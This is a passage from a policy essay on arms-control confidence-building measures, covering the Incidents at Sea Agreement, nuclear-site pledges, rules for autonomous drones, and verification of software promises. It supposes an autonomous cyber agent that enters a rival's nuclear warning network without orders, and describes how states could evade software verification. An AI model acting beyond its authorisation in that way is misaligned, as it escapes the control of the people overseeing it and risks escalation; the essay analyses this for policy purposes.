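In the case above, state A's software broke into state B's warning network. This violated no agreement because the two states had never agreed to stay out of such networks. A rule of conduct is an agreement by both sides to avoid specific acts. A notice or policy statement only tells a rival what a state is doing and leaves the state free to continue. Once both sides have ruled out an act, seeing it tells them more about the rival's intentions, because most of the people who did it out of carelessness or bravado have stopped.

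Suppose, with invented numbers, that one navy's pilots fly 100 mock attacks a year against a rival's ships, 98 out of bravado and two on the orders of a government preparing for war. A captain who sees one coming has a 2% chance of facing one of the ordered flights. If the two navies ban mock attacks and pilots give up 90 of the harmless ones, ten remain and the chance rises to 20%. The drawback is that the eight remaining harmless flights are now much more alarming, so the navies need a way to discuss breaches.

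### The Incidents at Sea Agreement

American and Soviet crews harassed each other throughout the 1960s. Ships bumped, and aircraft made low passes and mock attacks. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber making repeated passes at the American carrier *Essex* crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its entire crew (Pedrozo 2012, *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*). The United States had proposed talks that spring, and the Soviet Union accepted in 1970. The negotiators, mostly naval staff with a practical problem to solve, needed only two nine-day sessions, according to the encyclopedia entry *Incidents‐At‐Sea Treaty, U.S.–Soviet*. The two countries signed the agreement in Moscow on 25 May 1972.

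The main rules are:

- Ships must keep clear of each other and must not disrupt the other side's formations or flight operations.
- A ship on surveillance must keep far enough away to avoid "embarrassing or endangering" the ship it is watching.
- Nobody may simulate an attack, launch objects towards the other side's ships or shine lights on their bridges.
- Pilots must not perform aerobatics over ships or drop hazardous objects near them.
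- Each side normally gives three to five days' notice of anything that could endanger ships or aircraft.

A 1973 protocol extended the ban on simulated attacks to civilian ships. The agreement doesn't limit the number of ships or weapons, and at American insistence it has no rules for submarines operating against other submarines. It also sets no minimum distances, which the Soviet Union wanted but the US Navy refused, as Moss recounted in a 2018 article for the U.S. Naval Institute.

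Complaints went through the naval attachés in the two capitals, and once a year officers from both navies met to review them. *Trust Began with a Lie* (Winkler, 2016) describes the first review, held in Washington in May 1973. The American admiral in charge told his delegation not to posture or look for secrets, and to accept that the Russians might sometimes be right.

The reviews continued even when US-Soviet relations were bad. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States complained of eight violations against the *Harlan County*, a ship it had sent to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea. The head of the US Navy considered postponing the review due in Moscow that May. A Pentagon lawyer argued that the review existed for complaints like these, and that if it were postponed, the Soviets might claim the United States had breached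 the agreement. The delegation went but declined the lavish outings, according to Winkler (2022) in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations*.

Both sides changed their behaviour because of the meetings. US Navy Secretary John Lehman said in 1983 that when a pattern of Soviet harassment appeared, his officers raised it at the next review "and those practices stopped". After Soviet complaints, the Americans changed how their fighters approached Soviet bombers. Later in 1983, Soviet ships harassed the American and Japanese crews searching for the wreck of the Korean airliner that Soviet forces had shot down. The United States protested under the agreement and the harassment ended.

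The incident figures are less reliable than these stories. Pedrozo writes that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years, but he takes the numbers from another author and does not say what counted as an incident. According to the Naval Historical Foundation's review, *Incidents at Sea*, Winkler's own book lists only about 250 confrontations. That would be less than three years' worth at 100 a year, so the two counts must use different definitions. Lehman said in 1985 that incidents were "way down" from the 1960s and early 1970s, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Incidents probably did fall, but it is uncertain by how much.

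The agreement may not deserve all the credit, because relations between the two countries were improving anyway in 1972. Better evidence comes from times when relations were bad. During the Arab–Israeli war of 1973, nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean without a serious incident. Winkler's dissertation, *Cold War at sea*, finds that conduct stayed mostly correct in the 1980s too, even though a more assertive American strategy brought the fleets into closer contact. He concludes that the navies' own channel changed their behaviour more than ordinary diplomacy did.

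An American delegate thought the Soviet navy valued the agreement partly for prestige, because dealing directly with the US Navy set it apart from the other Soviet services.

The rules worked less well when the two sides disagreed about where ships were allowed to be. In February 1988, two Soviet warships rammed two American ones that had entered waters off Crimea to assert a right of passage. Russian pilots later resumed close passes, and in April 2016 attack aircraft repeatedly flew low past the destroyer *Donald Cook* in the Baltic. The US Navy complained at that June's review in Naples, according to Stars and Stripes' *Navy chief Russia US affirm safety at sea pact amid increased incidents* (2016), but a Russian fighter came within about 50 feet of an American patrol plane the next year. The navies met again in Moscow in May 2021, according to the U.S. Navy's *U.S. and Russian Navies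 Hold Annual INCSEA Consultations in Moscow* (2021). That was apparently their last review before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

### Nuclear accidents and nuclear sites

The 1971 US–Soviet agreement on nuclear accidents requires each side to report unidentified objects on its warning systems. It also contains two rules of conduct. If an accident or an unauthorised act might set off a nuclear weapon, the owner must try to make the weapon harmless or destroy it. In any other unexplained nuclear incident, each side must act in a way that makes misreading less likely. The second rule is sensible but so general that neither government could easily prove a breach. The agreement also requires states to report interference with warning systems but doesn't forbid it.

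India and Pakistan chose a narrower rule, agreeing in December 1988 not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. Every January since 1992 they have exchanged lists of the sites and their coordinates. A breach would be hard to hide or excuse because reactors do not move and the attacker would already know where they were.

The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025, which Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) calls a rare conventional conflict between nuclear powers, tested the pledge. India launched air strikes deep inside Pakistan, and rumours spread that it had hit a suspected nuclear storage site in the Kirana Hills. India's air force denied it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency said no Pakistani nuclear facility had leaked radiation, so the pledge seems to have held. But India struck an air base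 in Rawalpindi, near the headquarters of the organisation that manages Pakistan's nuclear arsenal. The pledge covers places that contain nuclear material but not the command system, which an enemy could damage without attacking any of those places.

### Why the US–China rules are weaker

In 2014 the United States and China supplemented their maritime safety talks with rules of behaviour for encounters at sea and in the air. Close encounters continued, and in 2018 a Chinese destroyer came dangerously near the American destroyer *Decatur*. Eurasia Review's *Time For A US-China Incidents At Sea Agreement?* then described the existing understandings as ambiguous and voluntary, and suggested a binding agreement.

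Pedrozo, a former legal adviser to the US Pacific Command, thinks copying the Soviet agreement would be a mistake. Both superpowers wanted their fleets to roam freely, so they argued only about how ships behaved. China objects to any American surveillance ships in its exclusive economic zone, which extends up to 200 nautical miles from its coast. An agreement between navies would also not cover much of the harassment. In March 2009, two Chinese cargo ships working with government vessels tried to snag the sonar cable of the American surveillance ship *Impeccable*, then stopped in front of it and forced it to brake.

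Pedrozo also feared that an agreement would treat China's navy as an equal, which he said it was not. That objection is weaker now. In 2012 he counted 11 American aircraft carriers and no Chinese ones, but China now has three carriers and more warships than the United States. The equal standing he wanted to deny China was also part of why the Soviet navy honored its agreement.

### Autonomous ships and aircraft

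In *AI and International Stability* (Center for a New American Security, 2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed a version of the 1972 agreement to cover autonomous machines. A human captain can follow an instruction such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war", but an autonomous ship follows its programming even when the situation has changed. Its owner may be unable to recall it if the radio link fails. If it fires, the other side can't easily tell whether the shot was a deliberate signal from a government or a software error.

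The agreement Horowitz and Scharre propose would set rules for how autonomous systems behave around a rival's forces. It could also provide for notice of deployments in disputed areas and for talks between militaries. They would prefer self-enforcing rules, where a side that breaks the rule hurts itself. The ban on refusing to take prisoners works this way, since soldiers who expect no mercy will fight to the end. They suggest that each state could announce that its autonomous systems will fire only if fired upon, so that no system would fire first if every state did the same.

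The proposal's main advantage is that a breach would be fairly easy to see, because other states can watch what a drone does even though they can't read its code. But the two sides could disagree about who fired first. Suppose A's drone misclassifies a warning flare as an attack and shoots back, and B's drone registers an unprovoked shot and returns fire. Both drones have followed the rule, given how their software classified the events. The agreement would therefore need to list precisely what counts as being fired on.

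It would probably need fixed distances too. A human captain can judge whether a manoeuvre is "embarrassing" to another ship, and arguments can be settled at an annual meeting. Software can't make that judgement reliably, but it can stay 500 metres away. Russian officials still ask for fixed distances, and Moss thinks the idea should be reconsidered now that radar and satellite navigation make distances easy to measure.

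Faulty machines would also make a breach a less reliable sign of danger. In the example at the start of this section, ten mock attacks remained after the ban, two of them dangerous. If software errors caused another 40 harmless breaches, the dangerous share would fall from 20% to 4%, and captains would learn to ignore breaches. Regular reviews, where engineers could explain and fix the errors, would matter even more than they did in 1973.

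Horowitz and Scharre add two ideas. States could mark autonomous vehicles with lights or radio signals, though a state could fake the markings and a vehicle might switch between modes. States could also keep autonomous systems out of agreed areas. This would be relatively simple to check, but governments may think that staying out weakens their claim to the territory.

An armed force might refuse such rules because restraint can get its equipment destroyed. Before the First World War, the law required warships to stop merchant ships and see to the safety of their crews before sinking them. Submarines that surfaced to do so became easy targets, and navies stopped complying. A drone that must wait to be attacked before firing likewise gives the enemy the first shot. That loss may be acceptable for a cheap drone but less so for a large robotic warship. An enemy might also take a drone without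 shooting, as a Chinese navy crew did in December 2016 when it picked up an American underwater drone near the Philippines, which was returned some days later. Perry World House also notes that states want to keep their options open while a technology is new.

### Restraint in tracking submarines and mobile missiles

A state might promise not to use AI to hunt for the submarines and mobile launchers that a rival relies on for its second-strike capability. Diplomats have given the subject little attention. The Arms Control Association observes that talks on autonomous weapons have focused much more on the laws of war than on nuclear risks.

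A ban on the tracking itself would be almost impossible to verify, because the searching happens in a computer that combines sonar recordings, satellite images and intercepted signals, where the rival cannot see it. States could not sensibly agree to switch off the satellites, because the same satellites count missiles for arms control. A rival watches most mobile launchers from space, so there is little behaviour to regulate in their case.

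At sea, the two sides could instead restrict where sensors go by agreeing to keep anti-submarine ships and underwater drones out of certain waters where missile submarines patrol. A drone that broke this rule could be harder to detect than a ship, because a quiet drone might go unnoticed for months.

The United States has the most to lose from such a rule, since it has long been good at finding submarines. It refused to regulate submarine encounters in 1972. A protected zone might have prohibited the work of the *Harlan County* in 1980 and of the *Impeccable* in 2009, which was towing sonar designed to detect submarines. A zone would also shelter ordinary attack submarines, which threaten American carriers and have no nuclear role. In the South China Sea, accepting a zone could look like accepting China's claim to the water.

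A narrower rule against continuously following missile submarines with armed drones might be more acceptable. It would leave navies free to search for submarines but remove the threat closest to a standing first strike. The submarine's owner would still have to detect the drone to know that someone had broken the rule.

### Keeping automated attacks out of nuclear command

Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Jiang Tianjiao each proposed a rule for cyberattacks in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (September 2026). According to The Straits Times, Sisson would let only humans initiate AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would ban AI from deciding on its own to use nuclear weapons and ban autonomous attacks on nuclear command systems. He would also protect energy, finance and healthcare, and wants the two governments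 to agree on what "meaningful human control" means.

Jiang's and Sisson's proposals sound similar but might treat the same accident differently. State A's agent would have broken Jiang's rule by finding its own way into State B's warning network. State A would have broken Sisson's rule only if deploying the agent counts as initiating the attack. A clear agreement would require a person to specifically approve entry into each nuclear network.

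The victim could see an intrusion but not who or what had decided on it. Proving that a machine acted alone would take the attacker's records, and the next section discusses how hard that is. The rule could still be useful because it discourages the most convenient excuse, that the software acted on its own. Today a government can say this and claim to have done nothing wrong, but under either proposal it would be admitting a breach.

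Neither rule forbids an attack that a person orders. Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon, went further in his reply to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*. He suggested that the United States and China promise not to use AI to interfere with each other's NC3 at all. The victim would then have to show only that AI had taken part, but investigators might find it difficult to distinguish an AI agent from a skilled human hacker. The simplest rule would forbid interference by any means. A 1989 US–Soviet agreement on dangerous military activities is a partial precedent. It forbids interfering with command networks in ways that could injure people or damage equipment, so it might not cover blocking a warning satellite's data for an hour.

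Armed forces have strong reasons to object. In a war they may want to stop an enemy's missiles by disrupting the orders to launch them, which requires breaking into the network long beforehand. Intelligence agencies break in to learn what a rival is planning, and what they find is sometimes reassuring. A ban on "attacks" would permit this spying, but the victim usually can't tell a spy's program from a saboteur's. Requiring human approval would restrict them less, since it would not slow automatic defences inside a state's own networks. It would rule out automatic counterattacks that follow an intruder into the other side's nuclear systems.

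### A network that carries nuclear and conventional traffic

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council complained in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war. One scenario that is difficult for the cyber rule involves shared networks.

Suppose A and B are fighting over an island with conventional weapons. One of B's satellites carries orders both to the missile brigades that are sinking A's ships and to B's nuclear forces. A's AI program finds a way to disable the satellite's ground station, and one of A's generals approves the attack, perhaps without knowing that the satellite also carries nuclear orders. B then loses contact with some of its nuclear forces and must consider whether a nuclear strike is coming.

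A has complied with Sisson's rule, because a person started the attack. It has not crossed Jiang's red line either, because the program did not act alone. A rule that protected the satellite would have to define nuclear command, and each obvious definition creates problems.

| What the rule protects | Is A's attack a breach? | Who can tell | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every network that carries nuclear traffic | Yes | B at once, A perhaps only afterwards | B can shield its conventional forces by sending nuclear messages over their networks |
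| Nuclear command, against deliberate attack | Not if A wanted only to stop the anti-ship missiles | Only A | A can claim innocence whatever it intended |
| Listed networks that carry no conventional traffic | No, because the satellite does not qualify | Both, in advance | B has a reason to separate its traffic, but the list tells A where to aim |

The third definition resembles the wartime protection of hospitals, which can lose it if an army fights from inside them. It is the only definition that rewards the owner for making a mistake less likely. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese member of the dialogue, doubts that separating nuclear from conventional systems is practical, because many missiles, bombers and satellite channels serve both purposes. He would rely on better ways of judging a rival's intentions during a crisis. But separation isn't impossible for a rich country. The United States has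 been planning separate satellites for nuclear and conventional messages, both of which its protected communications satellites now carry.

The list is a bigger obstacle. India and Pakistan can exchange the coordinates of their reactors because each already knows roughly where the other's are. The addresses of the servers in a nuclear command network are secret, and a list of them would greatly help an attacker. The two sides could begin by listing objects they can't hide, such as early-warning satellites and their large ground stations.

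Even warning satellites have both nuclear and conventional uses. American ones also detect conventional missiles fired at American troops, so an enemy that agreed to spare them would give up a real advantage in a conventional war. That sacrifice seems worthwhile, because a state that suddenly can't see incoming missiles has the most reason to fear that some are on the way. Few armed forces would agree to spare every other shared system as well. For those, Sisson's rule would at least put the decision before a general, who could ask what else the satellite carries.

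## Verifying promises about software

If state A claims that its cyber agent entered state B's warning network without orders, B can check only by examining A's records and the agent itself. Pledges of human control are just as hard to check, because outsiders can't see what happens inside a command post. Udinmwen points out that neither the United States nor China has explained how anyone would monitor compliance with the Shenzhen understanding. According to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, the major nuclear-armed states are not holding talks on how to enforce the human-in-the-loop principle.

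### Why silos are easier to count than software

Cold War treaties relied heavily on "national technical means", the satellites and other sensors that a state uses to observe a rival from outside the rival's territory. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to use these means and not to interfere with the other's. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) borrows that wording for its draft agreement on advanced AI and cites similar language in later treaties, including New START.

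Missile silos are well suited to verification by repeated satellite photographs because they take a long time to build, have no civilian use and do not move.

A trained AI model is a file that a technician can copy to another computer in minutes or replace overnight, and satellite images of the building would not show the change. The same model can sort maintenance reports or rank signs of an attack, depending on what data it receives and who reads the output.

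On-site inspectors would also struggle to verify promises about software. Lin argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* that nobody can tell what a computer is doing without seeing the code actually running on it, and that a determined state could easily disguise the code's purpose. Even if a state gave inspectors honest access, they could establish less about an AI model than about an ordinary program, because the model's behaviour depends on a vast number of learned values that people can't read as rules. Lin concludes that limits on AI in nuclear command would be "fundamentally unverifiable".

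Arms inspectors have used physical measurements to tell apart weapons that look alike. The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors distinguished them with a detector that measured neutrons from the warheads, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026). Fujimoto and Benz find no equivalent for AI. Researchers are trying to work out what the parts of a model do, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept as conclusive.

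Lin's conclusion is most convincing for promises about what a model does. Promises about where people sit or which cables exist are easier to check, if the owner allows inspection.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that fear of cheating can't fully explain the shortage of agreements, because a state could always prove its honesty by opening its territory to inspectors. A state may still refuse because an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned weapons also learns how to attack the base. An agreement therefore needs enough transparency to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting side gains a military advantage, and sometimes no level of transparency meets both conditions.

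Their model follows two states that bargain over many rounds. The version here is a simplification, with one inspected state, one decision and invented numbers. Let T be the level of transparency, from 0 (no cooperation) to 10 (inspectors may go anywhere at any time). A deal must meet two conditions:

chance of detection at T × penalty for cheating ≥ gain from cheating

security lost by revealing T ≤ value of the agreement

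Suppose the penalty is 20, the gain from cheating is 8 and the agreement is worth 6 to the inspected state. To deter cheating, inspectors need at least a 40% chance of catching it, because the expected penalty (0.4 × 20 = 8) then equals the gain.

Suppose that for missile silos, each point of T raises the chance of detection by 10 percentage points and reduces security by one unit. For warning software, suppose each point raises the chance of detection by only five percentage points, because the owner can change the code after the inspectors leave, and reduces security by two units, because the inspectors are looking at the command system.

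| T | Silos: detection × penalty | Silos: security lost | Software: detection × penalty | Software: security lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| 6 | 12 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| 8 | 16 | 8 | 8 | 16 |

The two states can make a deal on silos at any T from 4 to 6. They can't make one on software, because inspectors would need a T of at least 8 and the owner can't accept more than 3.

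Doubling the penalty to 40 would not make the software deal worthwhile for the owner. It would lower the necessary T to 4, but the owner would still lose 8 units of security for an agreement worth 6. The deal would be worthwhile if cheating gained the owner only 2, because a T of 2 would then be enough to deter it and the owner would lose only 4 units of security.

The simplification leaves out parts of Coe and Vaynman's model. In the model, openness is dangerous because the inspecting side, having seen so much, may prefer to attack or build more weapons. The inspected side expects this and so refuses. Coe and Vaynman also assume that monitoring never leads to a false accusation. They note that frequent false accusations would make a deal harder to sustain, because a state might be punished even if it complied. Verifying promises about software would probably lead to many false accusations,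 since a routine update can look like tampering.

### What happened when states faced the trade-off

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without inspectors. The ships took years to build, mostly in the open, and spies and newspapers could follow the work. The same governments failed to limit aircraft, partly because a civilian factory could quickly switch to making bombers. Inspections might have solved that problem, but Britain feared they would reveal how far its military stocks had run down.

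Warning software is more like the aircraft than the battleships, because much of it is developed from commercial products. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, add that the more widely a technology spreads through a state's armed forces and economy, the more an inspection reveals about matters outside the agreement. This problem would be severe for a model used in both nuclear warning and ordinary intelligence analysis.

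Iraq shows how the trade-off can mislead the inspecting side. By 1996, Saddam Hussein's government had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors at presidential palaces and at the security office that had concealed the programmes. That office also protected Saddam, and American intelligence had penetrated earlier inspection teams while helping his opponents. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and in 2003 the United States invaded. Similarly, the rooms in a nuclear command post where an inspector would look for AI are among those an enemy would most like to destroy, so an inspector would learn little about the software inside from a refusal to open them.

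The INF Treaty gives reason for hope. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections, then realised that it could not accept them on its own territory. The final treaty relied partly on a sensor at a Soviet missile factory, which showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles. In terms of the example, the sensor reduced the security lost at each level of T.

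Soviet leaders had also come to think that inspection would do them less harm than they had feared. They decided that their officers were resisting it more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect military power. The harm from openness is therefore partly a matter of judgement, and leaders can overrule their officers' estimate of it. Overruling them would be harder for nuclear command, where officers have better reason to fear exposure.

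*Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that the information that confirms compliance can also help an enemy's planners. A new technology, such as a better sensor, may therefore worsen the trade-off between verification and security as easily as it improves it.

### Watching people instead of code

Several partial methods check the people and procedures around the software rather than the code. Foreign officers could watch a warning crew respond to a simulated alarm. They would see whether anyone looks at the raw radar data and whether the crew can reject the software's assessment in the time available. However, the hosts could rehearse the exercise, and the officers would not learn whether the crew does the same on a routine shift.

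Observers attend troop exercises under the Vienna Document, but no nuclear-armed state is known to have let a rival watch this kind of drill. The closest precedent came around New Year 2000, when the American and Russian governments worried that faulty software would misread the date and cause false alarms. Russian officers therefore spent about three weeks at an American air base in Colorado, watching missile-warning data alongside American officers. The Russians saw only the data the Americans chose to share, not the computers that produced it. The two governments later agreed to open a permanent centre in Moscow, but never opened it.

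A demonstration would test the software more directly. State A could run its warning program in front of B's experts, using recordings of sunlit clouds, a scientific rocket launch and a training exercise. The experts could also bring a few inputs of their own. This would prove that A has a program that can handle those cases, but not that the same program runs on the real network. B might also discover how to fool the program. A could protect itself by showing an older version, but B would then learn even less about the software in use. No government is known to have held such a demonstration for nuclear warning software.

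Reciprocal visits have a longer history. New START allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, but inspectors checked missiles, bombers and warheads. Visitors to a command post could note how many people are on duty and whether satellite and radar results appear on separate screens. They would also learn where the backup power and communications lines are. Su and colleagues observe that the structure of nuclear command differs greatly between states, so equal numbers of visits might reveal more about one side than the other. Coe and Vaynman expect more open societies to find monitoring easier, because their rivals already know more about them.

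Audits by each state's own inspectors would pose almost no security risk, because no foreigners would enter its facilities. Both governments could adopt the same standard, such as requiring that an officer see each sensor's result before software merges them, and have their own auditors check compliance every year. An honest government would find faults it had missed, but its rival would receive only a certificate, which a dishonest government would also issue.

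The United States has reviewed its own nuclear systems, but no two rivals are known to have audited theirs against a common standard for AI, and they don't yet have such a standard. Su and colleagues find that states have not defined which specific actions must remain under human oversight, so an auditor would not know what to look for.

A neutral inspector could in principle make the certificate more believable by going everywhere and reporting only whether the state complied. Both sides would have to trust that the inspector was impartial and that no spies had joined the team, and few governments would after what happened in Iraq. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable also doubted that a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects civilian nuclear sites, would suit AI. The report on the roundtable favours small confidence-building steps over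 trying to copy the nuclear inspection system.

### Checking cables and chips

Checking that networks are physically separate would give a more definite result. If a state promises that its AI has no connection to the computers that transmit launch orders, inspectors can trace the cables in a room and put a tamper-evident seal on the cabinet. They would know that no cable connected the two in that room on that day, and a broken seal on the next visit would call for an explanation. They could still miss a wireless link, a cable in another building or a program that somebody carried across on a drive.

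The inspection would also reveal the layout of the network. A sealed device like the INF factory sensor, built jointly by both sides, might reveal less if it reported only whether data had crossed a certain point. The owner would worry about what else the device recorded, and the inspectors would worry that the owner had bypassed it. Engineers can already check separation within their own government, but rival states are not known to have tried such checks on each other's nuclear command networks.

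Cryptography might let a state prove facts about its software without showing the software to anyone. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different string. State A could give State B the hash of its approved warning software. A security chip in the warning computer would later report the hash of the program the computer had loaded, and B would check whether the two matched. A could also use a zero-knowledge proof, a more advanced technique, to show that the program with that hash had passed an agreed test, while keeping the program secret.

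All this works only if B has reason to trust a chip inside a computer that A controls. A might also run a second, undeclared computer next to the first. A matching hash shows only that the software is unchanged, not that it is safe or that the officer reading its output questions it.

In the most detailed study of such methods, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, separate the task of checking what a state declares from the task of finding what it hides. They describe six ways to do both:

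- security features built into AI chips;
- taps on the network between chips;
- sensors that measure things like power use;
- whistleblower programmes;
- interviews with staff;
- national intelligence.

Some researchers think states could eventually verify rules on AI with confidence. Some of the chip features this would require are already common in commercial computing, where they protect against hackers. But much of the other technology does not exist yet or has not been seriously tested, and a state could probably evade the hardware methods until research is much further along.

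The study also addresses a different problem from nuclear command. Its methods are for AI projects that use thousands of chips for months, consume a lot of electricity and employ many people. Training the largest models takes that much computing power, but a finished model that classifies radar tracks might run on one server small enough to fit in a cupboard.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars to defeat verification, but finds that weak methods are worth having if states combine them. If three methods each have a 20% chance of catching a cheat and fail for unrelated reasons, together they would catch one 49% of the time (1 − 0.8³), more than the 40% that the earlier example required. But one hidden computer could defeat the seal, the hash and the demonstration at once. Each method also reveals some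 information, so combining them increases the security losses.

The methods that rely on people need no new technology. After the Gulf War, Iraq hid most of its biological weapons programme for years, and outsiders discovered it only when Saddam's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. But a state can't count on a defection. A missile officer who reported a violation to a foreign government would be committing treason and would need refuge abroad.

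Intelligence agencies could look for violations by breaking into the rival's command network, but the rules of conduct proposed by Brookings and others are meant to discourage such intrusions. A state may therefore have to choose between checking the pledge of human control and staying out of the network that the pledge covers. Satellites never posed this problem, because photographing a silo doesn't interfere with it.

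### Why governments wait

These methods would be easier to agree on before armed forces had built AI into their command systems. Governments rarely act that early, and *Controlling Tomorrow* (Canfil, 2019) attributes this to secrecy. A state that leads in a new technology keeps its work secret so that others can't copy it. Its rivals are secretive too, so the leader can't tell how quickly they are catching up and sees no urgent reason to bargain. By the time it finds out, the technology is usually emerging or already in service. Only an unusually farsighted leader, one that suspects its advantage will be brief, has much reason to offer limits in advance.

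Canfil supports the argument with a formal model, data on anticipatory agreements since 1850, and case studies of weather weapons and systems for launching weapons from the deep sea. States restricted both kinds of technology in the 1970s, so early agreement is possible. But neither had become central to any state's military plans, whereas AI is now becoming central.

American policy fits this account fairly well. Bessent told CNBC after the Shenzhen meeting, according to The Straits Times, that American laboratories must keep their lead and that China was "probably many years behind" in building its own chips. An official who believes that has little reason to trade away military uses of AI. If Canfil is right, American officials will want limits at about the time they become hardest to get.

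Some analysts would reject them even then. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) emphasise how much AI could add to a state's power. This is a serious argument against limits on AI in general, or on AI that hunts for submarines. It is a weaker argument against a ban on machine launch, because a state that accepted one would give up very little power.

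Lack of interest may be a bigger obstacle than lack of technology. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* says that the two sides must first be open to a deal in principle, and expresses doubt that they are. The decline in new agreements with independent verification also began long before the current wave of AI. Uppsala University (2026) counts 17 in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

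### Pledges that neither side wants to break

Coe and Vaynman set aside the case in which a state does not want to arm, because it would then need no agreement. That case may be the most important one for a pledge against machine launch. Lin knows of no serious proposal to let a computer decide whether to launch, and most leaders have good reason to keep that decision for themselves. If a state gains nothing by cheating, the first condition in the example holds even when T is zero. If it gains 1, a 5% chance of detection is enough, and leaks or ordinary spying might provide that.

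Bessent made a similar point when he said the Shenzhen understanding had "nothing to do with competition".

Even if neither side wants to break a promise, making it can be useful at home, though it won't do much to reassure a suspicious rival. Officials change, and contractors will keep offering faster systems. A general who wants to reject one can point to what the president promised. The promise also gives foreign diplomats a reason to ask questions when a budget or a speech seems to contradict it. *Rethinking the Unthinkable* (2019) reports that many supporters of binding treaties turned to voluntary measures in the 1990s because they expected these measures to reduce nuclear dangers faster.

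The argument fails when one side does want to cheat. The 1972 convention banning biological weapons had no inspections, and after signing it the Soviet Union secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Promises not to use AI to track submarines, or to keep it out of early warning, are closer to that case, because breaking them could bring a real military advantage.

A government can also change its mind. If it came to believe that an enemy could find its submarines or kill its leaders in the first minutes of a war, automated retaliation might start to look attractive. Its pledge would still be on record, and without some form of verification, its rivals might not learn of the change.

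## What research shows about whether such measures work between rivals

The case for the measures described so far rests mostly on reasoning about what they should do. Governments would like better evidence before relying on them, but it is hard to get because no two states have ever fought a nuclear war.

### Why decades of peace prove little

The absence of nuclear war between Washington and Moscow since 1963 is weak evidence about whether that year's hotline and the agreements after it reduced the risk, even if they halved it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of nuclear war was 1% a year without these measures, and that they either changed nothing or cut it to 0.5%. The chance of 63 years without nuclear war would be 53% if they changed nothing and 73% if they halved the risk. An analyst who began with even odds on the two possibilities would now be only 58% confident that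 the measures worked.

Researchers count events that are smaller and more frequent than nuclear crises, such as border clashes or near-collisions between ships. This gives them more data, but the results may not apply to nuclear crises. For example, a rule that keeps ships apart may or may not help when a warning system reports incoming missiles.

States also choose when to sign, and they often do so when relations are already improving. Rivals that sign may therefore go to war less often even if the measures have no effect. In a hypothetical group of 100 pairs of rivals, half have improving relations. Over ten years, 10% of the improving pairs and 40% of the others go to war, whether or not they sign.

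| Relations | Pairs that sign | Wars among them | Pairs that don't sign | Wars among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improving | 40 | 4 | 10 | 1 |
| Not improving | 10 | 4 | 40 | 16 |
| All pairs | 50 | 8 (16%) | 50 | 17 (34%) |

The pairs that signed fought less than half as often, although the measures did nothing.

Selection bias can also make these measures look less effective than they are. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline because the Cuban missile crisis had frightened them. If frightened states are the most likely to sign agreements, the pairs that sign will be more dangerous than those that don't, and a measure that works may look useless. For a similar reason, the Observer Research Foundation's *Confidence Building Measures And Norm Diffusion In South Asia* (2021) tracks whether India and its neighbours followed agreed norms, but not whether their relations improved as a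 result.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Historians can find out whether officials used a measure and how they reasoned at the time. The best historical work on confidence-building measures concerns the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, because officers complained about particular practices and then saw them stop. This work still can't show what the two navies would have done without the agreement.

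The European record is less encouraging. Governments there developed CBMs because large military exercises worried them, yet exercises remained a source of conflict, according to *Is security still the chiefest enemy?* (2024), a history of the Cold War measures. One reason may be that the rules were based on troop numbers. The Helsinki measures asked for notice of manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops, but NATO's Able Archer exercise in November 1983 consisted mainly of messages between headquarters, whose staff practised the release of nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union put some of its nuclear-capable aircraft on higher alert, though historians still argue about how frightened Soviet leaders were.

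Statistical comparison needs many cases, and political scientists at the University of Tübingen have collected them. Bernauer, Brugger and colleagues, in *Dataset on Confidence-Building Measures*, list 303 treaties and organisations that applied to 125 pairs of rivals between 1945 and 2006. They grade each one from 1 to 5:

1. a single exchange of information, such as a declaration of peaceful intent;
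2. a single act of restraint, such as giving up a class of weapons;
3. repeated exchanges of information, which is where they put the Incidents at Sea Agreement;
4. repeated restraint with verification;
5. shared defence or foreign policy, as in NATO.

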